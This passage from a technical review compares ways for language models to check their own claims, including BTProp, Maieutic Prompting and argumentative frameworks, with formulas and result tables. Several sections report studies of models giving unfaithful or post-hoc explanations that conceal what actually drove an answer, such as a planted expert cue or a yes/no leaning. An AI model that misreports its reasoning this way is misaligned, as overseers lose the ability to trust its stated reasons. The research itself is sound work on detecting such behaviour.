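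Recognising one false reason is also not enough to overturn a verdict. Suppose the model gives "9677 is prime" a direct score under 0.2, so that BTProp's estimate starts at 0.29. If the model then writes a false factorisation and scores it under 0.2, the estimate rises only to 0.36. The model would have to write and reject three such factorisations to bring the estimate above 0.5.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still included claims that it rejected when asked about them separately. BTProp's templates put the verdict before the premises, the order that caused most of the errors, although a current reasoning model may do much of its reasoning before it writes the verdict.

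The closest thing to a retest is *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which asked 14 models the same three kinds of question and told them to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time, Llama-3 70B 87% and Llama-3 8B 89%. RedPajama 3B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest error rate, at 39%.

The design may explain this. The correct answer is always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators and flights, so a model that answered "no" to everything would be wrong only a third of the time. The wrong answer in each set also calls for a specific example (a factorisation, a senator or a route), and the stronger models may have favoured answers they could illustrate. Ravichander and colleagues did not test whether the models recognised their false claims in isolation, and nobody seems to have repeated that part of the experiment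 with a current model.

Chakrabarti (2026) reports in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that newer models still snowball in longer texts. In factual answers by Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. The ratio between these two probabilities rose from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. The larger models therefore made fewer errors, but their errors were more clustered.

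Some of this clustering may reflect difficult topics, although the pattern held when Chakrabarti considered only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. An intervention gives better evidence of cause and effect. Chakrabarti used a stronger model to identify risky points in the text and adjusted the first model's word probabilities there, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% across six models.

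Later errors in a run were also harder to detect with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that followed another than for the first in a run. BTProp is vulnerable to the same problem because the model writes several premises in one response, and a false one may lead to the next. Asking for each premise in a separate query would prevent that, but every premise would still come after a verdict.

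### Confidence before any reasoning

A model's leaning can influence its reasons even when it writes them before the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that fit what one already thinks. Wan and colleagues took a model's "belief" to be the probabilities it gives to the options of a multiple-choice question when it answers without reasoning. They measured the strength of this belief by its entropy:

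$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid Q) \log P(A_i \mid Q)$$

Here $P(A_i \mid Q)$ is the probability of option $A_i$ given the question $Q$, and $n$ is the number of options. An entropy of 1 means all options are equally likely, and 0 means the model puts all its probability on one option. If the only options are "true" and "false", a confidence score of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.72, and a score of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08.

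A belief $B$ could affect both the reasoning $R$ that the model writes and the way it uses that reasoning to reach an answer $A$. Wan and colleagues separate the two:

$$P(A, R \mid Q, B) = P(R \mid Q, B) \times P(A \mid Q, R, B)$$

They found signs of both effects, mainly in Mistral-7B's answers to common-sense questions. When the model's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that explained one answer and gave fewer grounds for excluding the others. The reasoning also more often supported the model's original answer, and its quality made less difference to the final answer.

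Only some of this is bias, since a confident model is often right and an easy question needs less reasoning. Cases where the model was confidently wrong at the start are more worrying, because reasoning rarely corrected them.

Wan and colleagues also had one model read reasoning written by another. They chose questions for which the reasoning seemed sufficient to establish a different answer from the one the reader model would have given. The table shows how often the reader model followed the reasoning.

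| Questions | Reasoning by | Answer by | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General common sense | Mistral | OLMo | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| General common sense | OLMo | Mistral | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral | OLMo | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | OLMo | Mistral | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The models resisted contrary reasoning more when their own belief was strong. That could be sensible when the reasoning was wrong, but the figures don't separate those cases from ones where the reasoning was right.

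BTProp's formula avoids the second effect, but nothing in the method prevents the first. A model that leans strongly toward one side will tend to write reasons for that side anyway, and a one-sided prompt then leaves out any reasons the model might have written for the other.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Post-hoc justification means constructing reasons for an answer that is already settled. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it by asking pairs of opposite questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, and its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model often answered no again,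 but its stated reason was now that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

In the full test, Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%. These models are no longer current, and the strict criteria miss milder cases.

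More reasoning didn't always help. Claude's rate rose slightly when it could reason at much greater length. It then invented reasons to answer some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information when its reasoning budget was short.

How much BTProp could catch depends on what the model changes between the two questions. The typical model changed the facts but not the argument in 52% of its unfaithful pairs, for example by giving different release dates for the same film. Two conflicting dates can't both be right, so scoring them separately might expose the error. In another 18%, the model changed only the argument. For example, it is true that India and Argentina are on different continents, so that premise would probably get a high score. Only the NLI filter could exclude it, by detecting that it doesn't settle which place is further south.

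Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the cause is uncertain, because changing the word order might lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer. But they could partly predict the model's leaning from its internal activity before it began reasoning, and differences in recall are a poor explanation for cases where the model changed its argument but used the same facts.

Their experiments with difficult mathematics provide some support for checking reasons separately. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for $n = 2$, which failed, and concluded that there were no solutions for any $n \geq 2$. When asked about this step in a new chat, the same model called it invalid. DeepSeek R1 also identified its own illogical steps. The result is weaker evidence for Claude, because a version of Claude had selected the faulty steps.

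Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. Ye and Durrett's reading test showed the same pattern.

### Reasoning backwards from an answer

It might seem enough to tell the model to ignore its verdict while it writes the premises. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that a similar instruction backfired. They gave Qwen3-4B questions with finished answers and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. One of their measures captures how much the visible answer steers the text:

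$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ H(r_t \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(r_t \mid Q, A, R_{<t}) \right]$$

$r_t$ is the next token (roughly, a word), $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far, and $T$ is the length of the full reasoning. $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token, first without the answer $A$ and then with it. A larger difference between the two means that the answer guides the writing more.

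Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words its reasoning shared with the answer, but increased this measure. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. They had more success when the model first wrote an abstract outline, with steps such as "plan", "retrieve" and "infer", and then filled it in. This reduced the word overlap, the steering effect and the amount of information about the answer in the reasoning.

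These answers were complete responses, which contain far more information than a verdict of "true" or "false", so the effect may be smaller in BTProp. Knowing the right answer also makes a good explanation easier to predict, so a high value isn't a sign of falsehood.

Backward explanations can also sound more insightful than the judgments they explain. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and genders, then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices. One model mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet in the basic version of the task it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. The study used only three exam answers, so it can't show how common this is.

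### Faithful reasons and true reasons

A reason is faithful if it helped to produce the verdict, and true if what it claims is the case, whether or not it influenced the verdict. A reason can have one property without the other, as *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) demonstrated with a planted cue. Eftekharizadeh began each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. Three small models chose that option about 22% of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen that option.

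| Model | Rise in choice of the wrong option | Explanations that attributed the choice to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, or a few dozen words, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. The cue could also have influenced explanations that didn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh could read the cue from the models' internal activity with high accuracy, but interventions on that activity did not settle whether the models used the cue when generating their explanations.

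Unfaithful explanations like these are nearly useless for finding out why a model made a mistake, but faithfulness matters much less when checking whether a statement is true. Suppose a model would normally accept the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but rejects it after reading that an expert disagrees. If the model then explains that the capital is Canberra, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the expert's influence, but it is true and it refutes the claim. The faithful explanation, that an expert said so, would be no evidence against the claim if the expert didn't exist.

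What makes a premise good evidence is that the model would have been less likely to produce it, and to score it highly, if the statement had the opposite truth value. For a contradicting premise with a high score, the strength of the evidence against the statement is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{high-scoring contradicting premise} \mid \text{statement false})}{P(\text{high-scoring contradicting premise} \mid \text{statement true})}$$

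In BTProp's tables, this ratio is about 1.5 for a score of at least 0.9, given that the model has written the premise. If a model can argue as convincingly against true statements as against false ones, the ratio is 1 and the premise is no evidence either way, even if it faithfully explains the verdict. The circularity objection is therefore strongest for models that write well but judge their own premises badly. It is weaker when the query about the premise leaves out whatever caused the original error. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, for example, a fresh query about a premise would not include the sentence about the expert.

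### Reasons for confidence in people

People also tend to justify answers they have already chosen. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, investigated whether this makes people overconfident by leading them to focus on evidence for their answer and disregard evidence against it. Some participants answered two-choice questions after listing reasons for and against both answers, then estimated the probability that their choice was right. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without the lists.

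In a second experiment, people chose an answer first and listed reasons afterwards. Giving a reason against their choice improved their calibration, but giving a reason for it did not. BTProp's contradicting premises differ from the reasons that helped, because they count against the statement but support the model's own verdict. The model is asked for reasons against its verdict only in a two-sided prompt.

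## What changes when the model must explain both answers?

A two-sided prompt makes the model argue both for and against its own verdict. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a full method in *Maieutic Prompting*, named after Socrates' practice of questioning people until contradictions in their views emerged. The user writes a statement as a question, adds "True, because", and lets the model finish the sentence, then does the same with "False, because". Given "War cannot have a tie? True, because", GPT-3 replied that in a war "there's always a victor and a loser".

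The model writes reasons for both answers without first choosing one, so a wrong choice can't stop it from giving reasons for the other. Jung and colleagues also expect the model to give more specific explanations when the prompt supplies an answer than when it leaves the answer open. If one reason would prove the statement and another would refute it, they can't both be true. With a two-sided prompt, the model only has to score a true reason higher than a false one, whereas a one-sided prompt may produce only false reasons, which the model has to recognise as false without anything to compare them with.

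Some statements don't have useful reasons both for and against them. The only reason to believe "9677 is prime" may be that it has no divisors except 1 and itself, which restates the claim. A model that wrongly believes 9677 isn't prime will probably reject the restatement too.

### Comparing a reason with its negation

Jung and colleagues test a reason by asking the model whether the reason is true and whether its negation is true. They create the negation by adding a phrase such as "It is wrong to say that" or by having the model rewrite the sentence. A reason has logical integrity if the model calls one true and the other false. GPT-3 failed a similar check when it answered "true" both to "One is a number that comes before zero" and to the same sentence with "after" in place of "before".

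Checking both a reason and its negation guards against a model's tendency to agree with everything. Suppose a model scores a reason at 0.9 and its negation at 0.8. BTProp would treat the 0.9 as evidence that the reason is true, since it never scores the negation. Maieutic Prompting would treat the reason as unreliable. But a reason can pass the check and still be false, because a model that has firmly learned a misconception will accept it and reject its negation.

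When a reason passes, the method stops exploring that branch. When it fails, the model has to explain the reason itself, again with "True, because" and "False, because". In the main experiments, the model wrote three reasons for each answer, then one reason each way for every reason that failed, so a tree had at most 18 reasons. The method finally removes any branch that ends in a reason without logical integrity. (The pseudocode in the paper expands the reasons that pass instead of those that fail, but the text and an example make the intended rule clear.)

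### Choosing the most consistent set of verdicts

Each reason at the end of a branch gets a belief weight, which compares the model's score for the reason $E$ with its score for the negation $\neg E$:

$$w_E = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid E) - P(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{P(\text{True} \mid E) + P(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}$$

If the two scores add up to one, the weight is the difference between them. In general the weight depends only on their ratio, so a low score for the negation matters more than a high score for the reason. For example, a reason scored 0.99 whose negation gets 0.49 has a weight of 0.34, while one scored 0.51 whose negation gets 0.01 has a weight of 0.96.

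The method must also determine how the reasons relate to the statement. Jung and colleagues first measured this by how much more likely the model was to write the reason after one answer than after the other. For a reason $E$, a statement $Q$ and an answer $A$, the weight of the link was

$$w_{E,Q,A} = \frac{P(E \mid Q, A)}{P(E \mid Q, A) + P(E \mid Q, \neg A)}$$

If the model were four times as likely to write a reason after "False" as after "True", the link between that reason and "False" would have a weight of 0.8. This measure can't relate reasons in different branches, so the final version uses an NLI model to compare every pair of statements in the tree. An entailment becomes the rule "if the first is true, the second is true", and a contradiction becomes "if the first is true, the second is false". Each of these rules has a weight of 1. Jung and colleagues also tried using the NLI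 model's probabilities as weights, but fixed weights worked better.

The weights and links may conflict. Jung and colleagues therefore use an existing program to solve weighted MAX-SAT (maximum satisfiability), the problem of labelling every statement true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

One example from the paper is the false statement that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. The reason against it is that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. Suppose the model also writes a reason for it, that Kirk commands a ship in the *Star Wars* films. This second reason and all the scores here are invented for illustration. The reason against scores 0.9 and its negation 0.2, which gives it a weight of (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.64. The reason for scores 0.65 and its negation 0.35, which gives it a weight of 0.30. A link of weight 1 connects each reason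 to the statement. When the solver labels a reason false, that reason's link is satisfied whether the statement is true or false.

| Statement | Reason against | Reason for | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | 0.64 + 1 + 1 = 2.64 |
| true | false | true | 0.30 + 1 + 1 = 2.30 |
| true or false | false | false | 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| true or false | true | true | 0.64 + 0.30 + 1 = 1.94 |

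The remaining two combinations have lower totals, so the method answers "false". It would give the same answer even if the model had scored the original statement at 0.99, because the belief weights come only from the reasons at the ends of the branches. BTProp, by contrast, always counts the statement's own score.

The two methods also treat the reasons differently. Under BTProp's hidden Markov tree, the score of 0.9 multiplies the odds that Kirk is part of *Star Wars* by 0.66. The score of 0.65 multiplies them by 0.83, so the reason for the statement counts slightly against it because its score is only moderate. BTProp's estimate would be 0.35 before it considers the statement's own score. MAX-SAT gives only the answer "false", not a probability, although the gap between the two best totals (0.34 here) could serve as a rough measure of confidence.

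MAX-SAT also ignores some useful evidence. Suppose the model rejected the reason for the statement, scoring it at 0.2 and its negation at 0.9. Unless the statement itself entails that reason, the solver would label the reason false whichever answer it chose, so the reason would not affect the choice. But in Ye and Durrett's reading test, a false explanation was strong evidence that the answer was wrong. BTProp uses such evidence, though perhaps too cautiously.

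Both methods can count a repeated reason more than once. If the model wrote three versions of the claim that Kirk commands a ship in *Star Wars*, each with a weight of 0.30, they would total 0.90 and outweigh the single reason against. Starting with three reasons for each answer reduces this risk, but removing branches can still leave one side with more reasons. Because the link weights are fixed, the method also can't represent how strongly a reason supports its conclusion.

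### Results with GPT-3

Jung and colleagues tested the method on text-davinci-001, a long-obsolete version of GPT-3, using three datasets. Com2Sense contains common-sense statements in pairs with opposite answers. CSQA 2.0 contains common-sense questions written to mislead a model, and CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things, as in "Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick?" The table gives accuracy in per cent on each dataset's development set.

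| Dataset | Direct question | Self-consistency | Maieutic Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Com2Sense | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| CREAK | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

Self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning, here 20, and takes the most common answer. It used more explanations than the largest possible tree, so the amount of text can't account for the difference. Jung and colleagues chose the settings using the development sets, but accuracy on the separate test sets was similar (75.0%, 68.3% and 85.3%).

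The method was also good at telling similar statements apart. On the Com2Sense test set, it judged both statements in a pair correctly 68.7% of the time, 6.3 points below its accuracy on single statements. UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained on the task, had nearly the same accuracy on single statements (71.3%) but got both statements right in only 51.3% of pairs.

The gain was much smaller on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Maieutic Prompting reached 60.7%, compared with 58.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 56.3% for asking the question directly. Splitting each question into two or three simpler ones beforehand raised Maieutic Prompting's accuracy only to 61.4%.

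Two-sided prompting seems to account for part of the improvement. When the model wrote explanations without being given an answer, accuracy on Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 68.4%, a difference of only about 16 of the 402 statements in the development set. This result also doesn't settle whether two-sided prompts are better than one-sided ones, because the model in this test explained before answering, whereas a one-sided prompt asks for reasons after an answer. Replacing the NLI links with the original likelihood measure lowered accuracy more, to 65.6%.

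The size of the tree mattered even more. With only one level of reasons, accuracy was 61.3%, about the same as self-consistency. A second level raised it to 72.5%, and a third made no difference (72.4%). Having GPT-3 argue both sides therefore helped only when it could also explain reasons it had judged inconsistently, presumably because a one-level tree has to discard them. Accuracy also rose with width, from 62.4% with one reason per answer to 66.5% with two and 72.5% with three, but five or ten brought no further gain. Jung and colleagues suggest that deeper trees drift off topic and wider ones become repetitive.

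True reasons didn't guarantee a correct answer. Six language-processing experts rated the reasons that the solver had accepted as true for 100 CSQA 2.0 questions, half of which had been answered wrongly. For the wrongly answered questions, the experts rated all the accepted reasons as factual in 42% of cases, and all of them as helpful for reaching the correct answer in 23%. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, so a good case could be made for the "wrong" one. Checking whether the reasons are true can't resolve such questions, and it failed on BTProp's statement about the adoption of Linux for much the same reason.

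### Why it did worse in BTProp's tests

Hou and colleagues later compared Maieutic Prompting with BTProp at detecting hallucinations, and it did badly. They report F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. If $F$ is the F1 score and $a$ the accuracy, both as fractions, the share of all tested statements that are false and correctly flagged is

$$\frac{F(1-a)}{2(1-F)}$$

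The last column applies this formula to the published results for gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Dataset | Method | F1 | Accuracy | False statements caught per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science | Direct question | 42.1 | 81.6 | 7 |
| FELM-Science | Maieutic Prompting | 27.2 | 82.6 | 3 |
| FELM-Science | BTProp | 56.5 | 81.6 | 12 |
| FactCheckGPT | Direct question | 53.6 | 71.5 | 16 |
| FactCheckGPT | Maieutic Prompting | 35.0 | 72.2 | 7 |
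| FactCheckGPT | BTProp | 60.2 | 75.3 | 19 |

Maieutic Prompting had the highest accuracy of the three on FELM-Science, but labeling every segment true would be about equally accurate. Assuming one segment in six is false, Maieutic Prompting caught about 20% of the false segments and BTProp about 70%. For each method, just under half of the flagged segments were false. Maieutic Prompting's main fault was that it accepted too many false statements. With Llama-3-8B, it again had a much lower F1 than BTProp (22.9 against 51.3 on FELM-Science, and 39.8 against 55.3 on FactCheckGPT).

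Some of the gap comes from how Hou and colleagues calculated F1. They chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1, but a method that produces only true-or-false verdicts has no cut-off to adjust. On FELM-Science, any method with an adjustable cut-off can get an F1 of about 28 by flagging everything. Maieutic Prompting scored lower than that with both models, even though its verdicts may be more informative than flagging everything.

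BTProp also used more than premises. When Hou and colleagues restricted it to premises, its F1 on FELM-Science fell from 56.5 to 40.4. That is still 13 points above Maieutic Prompting, but less than half the original gap. The adjustable cut-off could explain some or all of the remaining gap.

Hou and colleagues attribute Maieutic Prompting's poor results to the task, since Jung and colleagues designed the method for common-sense statements. The small gain on StrategyQA supports this explanation. Statements with several claims can't fully explain the poor results, because the method also did badly on FactCheckGPT, where each statement contains only one fact.

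The prompts are another possible cause. Hou and colleagues reused the worked examples that Jung and colleagues wrote for CREAK, while BTProp had its own prompts. A model may not learn how to explain a claim about chemistry from short examples about fictional characters. Hou and colleagues also used models trained to follow instructions, which may respond to an unfinished sentence differently from GPT-3. Nobody appears to have tested better prompts, so it is unclear how much they would help.

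The method itself could also be at fault. It ignores the model's direct answer, which was a better detector in all four comparisons. It also treats any reason that passes the negation check as reliable, whereas BTProp assumes that even a score above 0.9 is often wrong. Testing whether asking for both sides helps would require comparing one-sided and two-sided prompts with the same model, examples, NLI model and calculation, which neither paper does.

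### Evidence from newer models

Maieutic Prompting appears not to have been tested on a model from 2025 or 2026, but its negation check would probably reject fewer reasons now. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both a question and its negation correctly in 92% to 99% of cases. The rate for double negation was 85% to 98%. The check produces a double negation when it adds "It is wrong to say that" to a reason that is already negative, such as "Carrots do not improve night vision". Most of the test questions were logic problems built from templates, so the models may be less consistent about facts.

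If a model nearly always passes the check, passing is little evidence that a reason is true. The numerical weights could still be informative, but only if the model scores the negation sensibly. Imel and Jin (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this by asking small open models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite, which should sum to one. Qwen3-4B's answers summed to 1.18 on average over 2,304 cases, so it tended to overrate whichever version it saw. In a controlled test with three models, swapping a claim for its opposite caused two to ten times as much inconsistency as paraphrasing it.

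The prompts in this experiment also contained the model's previous estimate and the estimates of simulated peers, so the figures may not apply to a bare true-or-false question. Imel and Jin also tried a repair. If the claim gets $p$ and its opposite gets $p'$, the claim's repaired score is $(p + 1 - p')/2$. Scores of 0.70 and 0.48 would become 0.61 for the claim and 0.39 for its opposite. This reduced the average error over the two wordings. But in a simulation that fed the models' answers back in for several rounds, the repaired scores ended up better than the more accurate wording for only one of the three models.

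Models have more difficulty answering a negated question than judging a statement. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave open and commercial models pairs of prompts that differed only by a negation. The negation ruled out the original answer, but the models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. Having a model write the negated version of a reason could therefore be riskier than negating the reason with a fixed phrase.

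*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* provides evidence for two-sided reasons themselves, from tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and other models. Its method uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that explanations written for opposite answers contradict each other, then subtracts the average from one to get a consistency score. It combines this score with the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false", so confidence is high only if both the score and the gap are high.

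The combined score was better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words, as measured by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, the gap fell from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points, and for GPT-4o-mini on claims that require several facts, it fell from 39.4 to 20.8. These gains required no outside sources, but the paper's improvements in verdicts involved retrieval, so they provide little evidence about self-checking.

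A model gets a high consistency score if it refuses to argue both sides, for example by naming Canberra even when told to assume that Sydney is the capital. A model that follows the instruction might write a convincing case for each city, and the contradiction would make it look uncertain. Maieutic Prompting can use both kinds of response. If the model writes an objection after "True, because", the NLI model can link it to the answer "false". If the model argues both sides, the belief weights can favour one of them.

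Comparing the two explanations works only if the one for the correct answer tends to be better. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) had GPT-4 rate competing explanations of news claims. GPT-4 generally rated explanations for the correct verdict as sounder and more informative, though the difference was smaller for half-true claims. The explanations drew on evidence about each claim, so the difference might be smaller for a model working from memory. GPT-4 may also have favoured explanations for the verdict it would have given without them.

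The quality of the arguments may also depend on whether the claim is true. *CRAVE* (2025), another two-sided method, reports that language models write strong reasoning in support of true claims, but weaker and often less accurate reasoning when a claim is false. It therefore uses a smaller model to make the final decision based on the claim and both sets of reasons. That model is trained on claims labelled true or false, so the method needs outside information that Maieutic Prompting does not need.

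## How can arguments for and against a claim be weighed by strength?

The weighted MAX-SAT step in Maieutic Prompting gives every logical link the same weight, however strong the reason. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, argumentative language models (ArgLLMs), that accounts for differences in strength. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. A fixed formula then combines the scores into a strength for the claim between 0 and 1. If the strength is above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

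The arguments and scores form a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments, a list of which ones support or attack which others, and a starting score (the base score) for each. "Bipolar" refers to the two relations, support and attack, and "quantitative" refers to the scores. The claim is the argument at the top of a tree, and the arguments directly below it support or attack it, as supporting and contradicting premises do.

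The model writes one short argument for the claim and, in a separate query, one against it. It is then given each argument alongside the claim and scores how compelling the argument is from 0% to 100%. The instructions are to consider both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. "Rex barks" could therefore get a moderate score as an argument that Rex is a dog, whereas BTProp's filter should discard it. However, a low score doesn't show whether the argument is false or irrelevant. The model's judgment of the claim can also influence the score, because the claim is in the prompt. BTProp avoids this by having the model score each premise alone.

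### Combining the scores

Freedman and colleagues use a rule with the name DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporting arguments have strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the total support is

$$v_s = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

The total attack $v_a$ follows from the attacking arguments in the same way, and a side with no arguments has a total of 0. The rule then adjusts the claim's base score $v_0$:

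$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s \geq v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a > v_s \end{cases}$$

The claim's score starts at its base score and moves part of the way towards 1 if total support is greater than total attack, or towards 0 if total attack is greater. The difference between the two totals determines how far it moves.

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter with a strength of 0.8 and one attacker with a strength of 0.6. The difference is 0.2, so the claim rises a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.6. A second attacker with a strength of 0.5 brings the total attack to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Support and attack are now equal, so the claim returns to 0.5.

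Freedman and colleagues count the tied claim as false, because they require a strength greater than 0.5. Some later papers require only 0.5 or more, so the same claim counts as true. Neither choice has much justification, since the two sides are equally strong.

Arguments can also have their own supporters and attackers. An argument with a strength of 0.5 against the attacker at 0.6 would reduce that attacker's strength to 0.3 before it affects the claim. In the example with one argument on each side, this would raise the claim's strength from 0.6 to 0.75.

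The choice of rule can change the verdict. Freedman and colleagues also tested the quadratic energy rule, which subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get a difference $E$. The claim's strength moves a fraction $E^2/(1+E^2)$ of the way towards 1 if $E$ is positive, or towards 0 if $E$ is negative. The table applies both rules to a claim that starts at 0.5.

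| Supporters | Attackers | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | three at 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| ten at 0.6 | three at 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Under quadratic energy, the second row is no longer a tie. The third row shows that both rules can count a repeated reason several times, as BTProp does. If the three attackers were paraphrases of one argument, the correct result would be the one in the first row. DF-QuAD limits this overcounting because it caps each total at 1, but the cap also makes it insensitive to real differences in the amount of evidence. In the last row, ten arguments on one side and three on the other barely change the claim's strength. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, which used at most one supporter and one attacker for each argument, the two rules had similar accuracy, with quadratic energy slightly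 behind.

Both rules also treat a bad argument as weak evidence for its own side. If the only argument is an attacker with a score of 0.1, DF-QuAD lowers the claim's score from 0.5 to 0.45. BTProp would raise its estimate in a similar case, which fits Ye and Durrett's findings about false explanations better.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues turned three sets of questions into true or false claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams and includes background information for each claim. Each test used 500 claims, half of them true. The seven main models ranged from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o mini, and all are now old.

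The claim's base score was either 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, or the model's own stated confidence in the claim. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven models, calculated from the published results. The ArgLLMs in the table used one argument for the claim and one against it.

| Dataset | Direct question | Chain of thought | Stated confidence | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, claim starts at stated confidence |
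|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 72.4 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 66.6 | 73.6 |
| StrategyClaim | 66.4 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| MedClaim | 60.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought prompting, which is fair for the last column. But the most informative comparison is between that column and stated confidence, because the two differ only in the arguments. Adding the arguments changed average accuracy by +1.1, +0.7 and −1.0 points, which is almost nothing overall. When the arguments alone determined the verdict, accuracy was four to six points lower than when the model stated its confidence.

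Arguments can have little effect on a claim's score, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model Mixtral scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's starting score must have been about 0.71, so the arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

A second level of arguments made little difference, and a larger model didn't change the pattern. On MedClaim, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly, 83% when used as an ArgLLM that started from its stated confidence, and 74% when only the arguments counted.

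The arguments might have done better with other prompts. Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of writing and scoring prompts on smaller sets of claims. The combination they chose was the best when the claim had its own score (67.5%), but only about average when the claim started at 0.5 (61.3%, compared with 63.8% for the best). One of the stronger combinations used a prompt that told the model to argue like a professional debater, even against its own opinion. With Mixtral on 200 claims about misconceptions, this prompt and a different scoring prompt reached 77.0% from arguments alone, compared with 69.0% for the chosen pair. This is only one result among many, but it suggests that the prompts caused some of the weakness.

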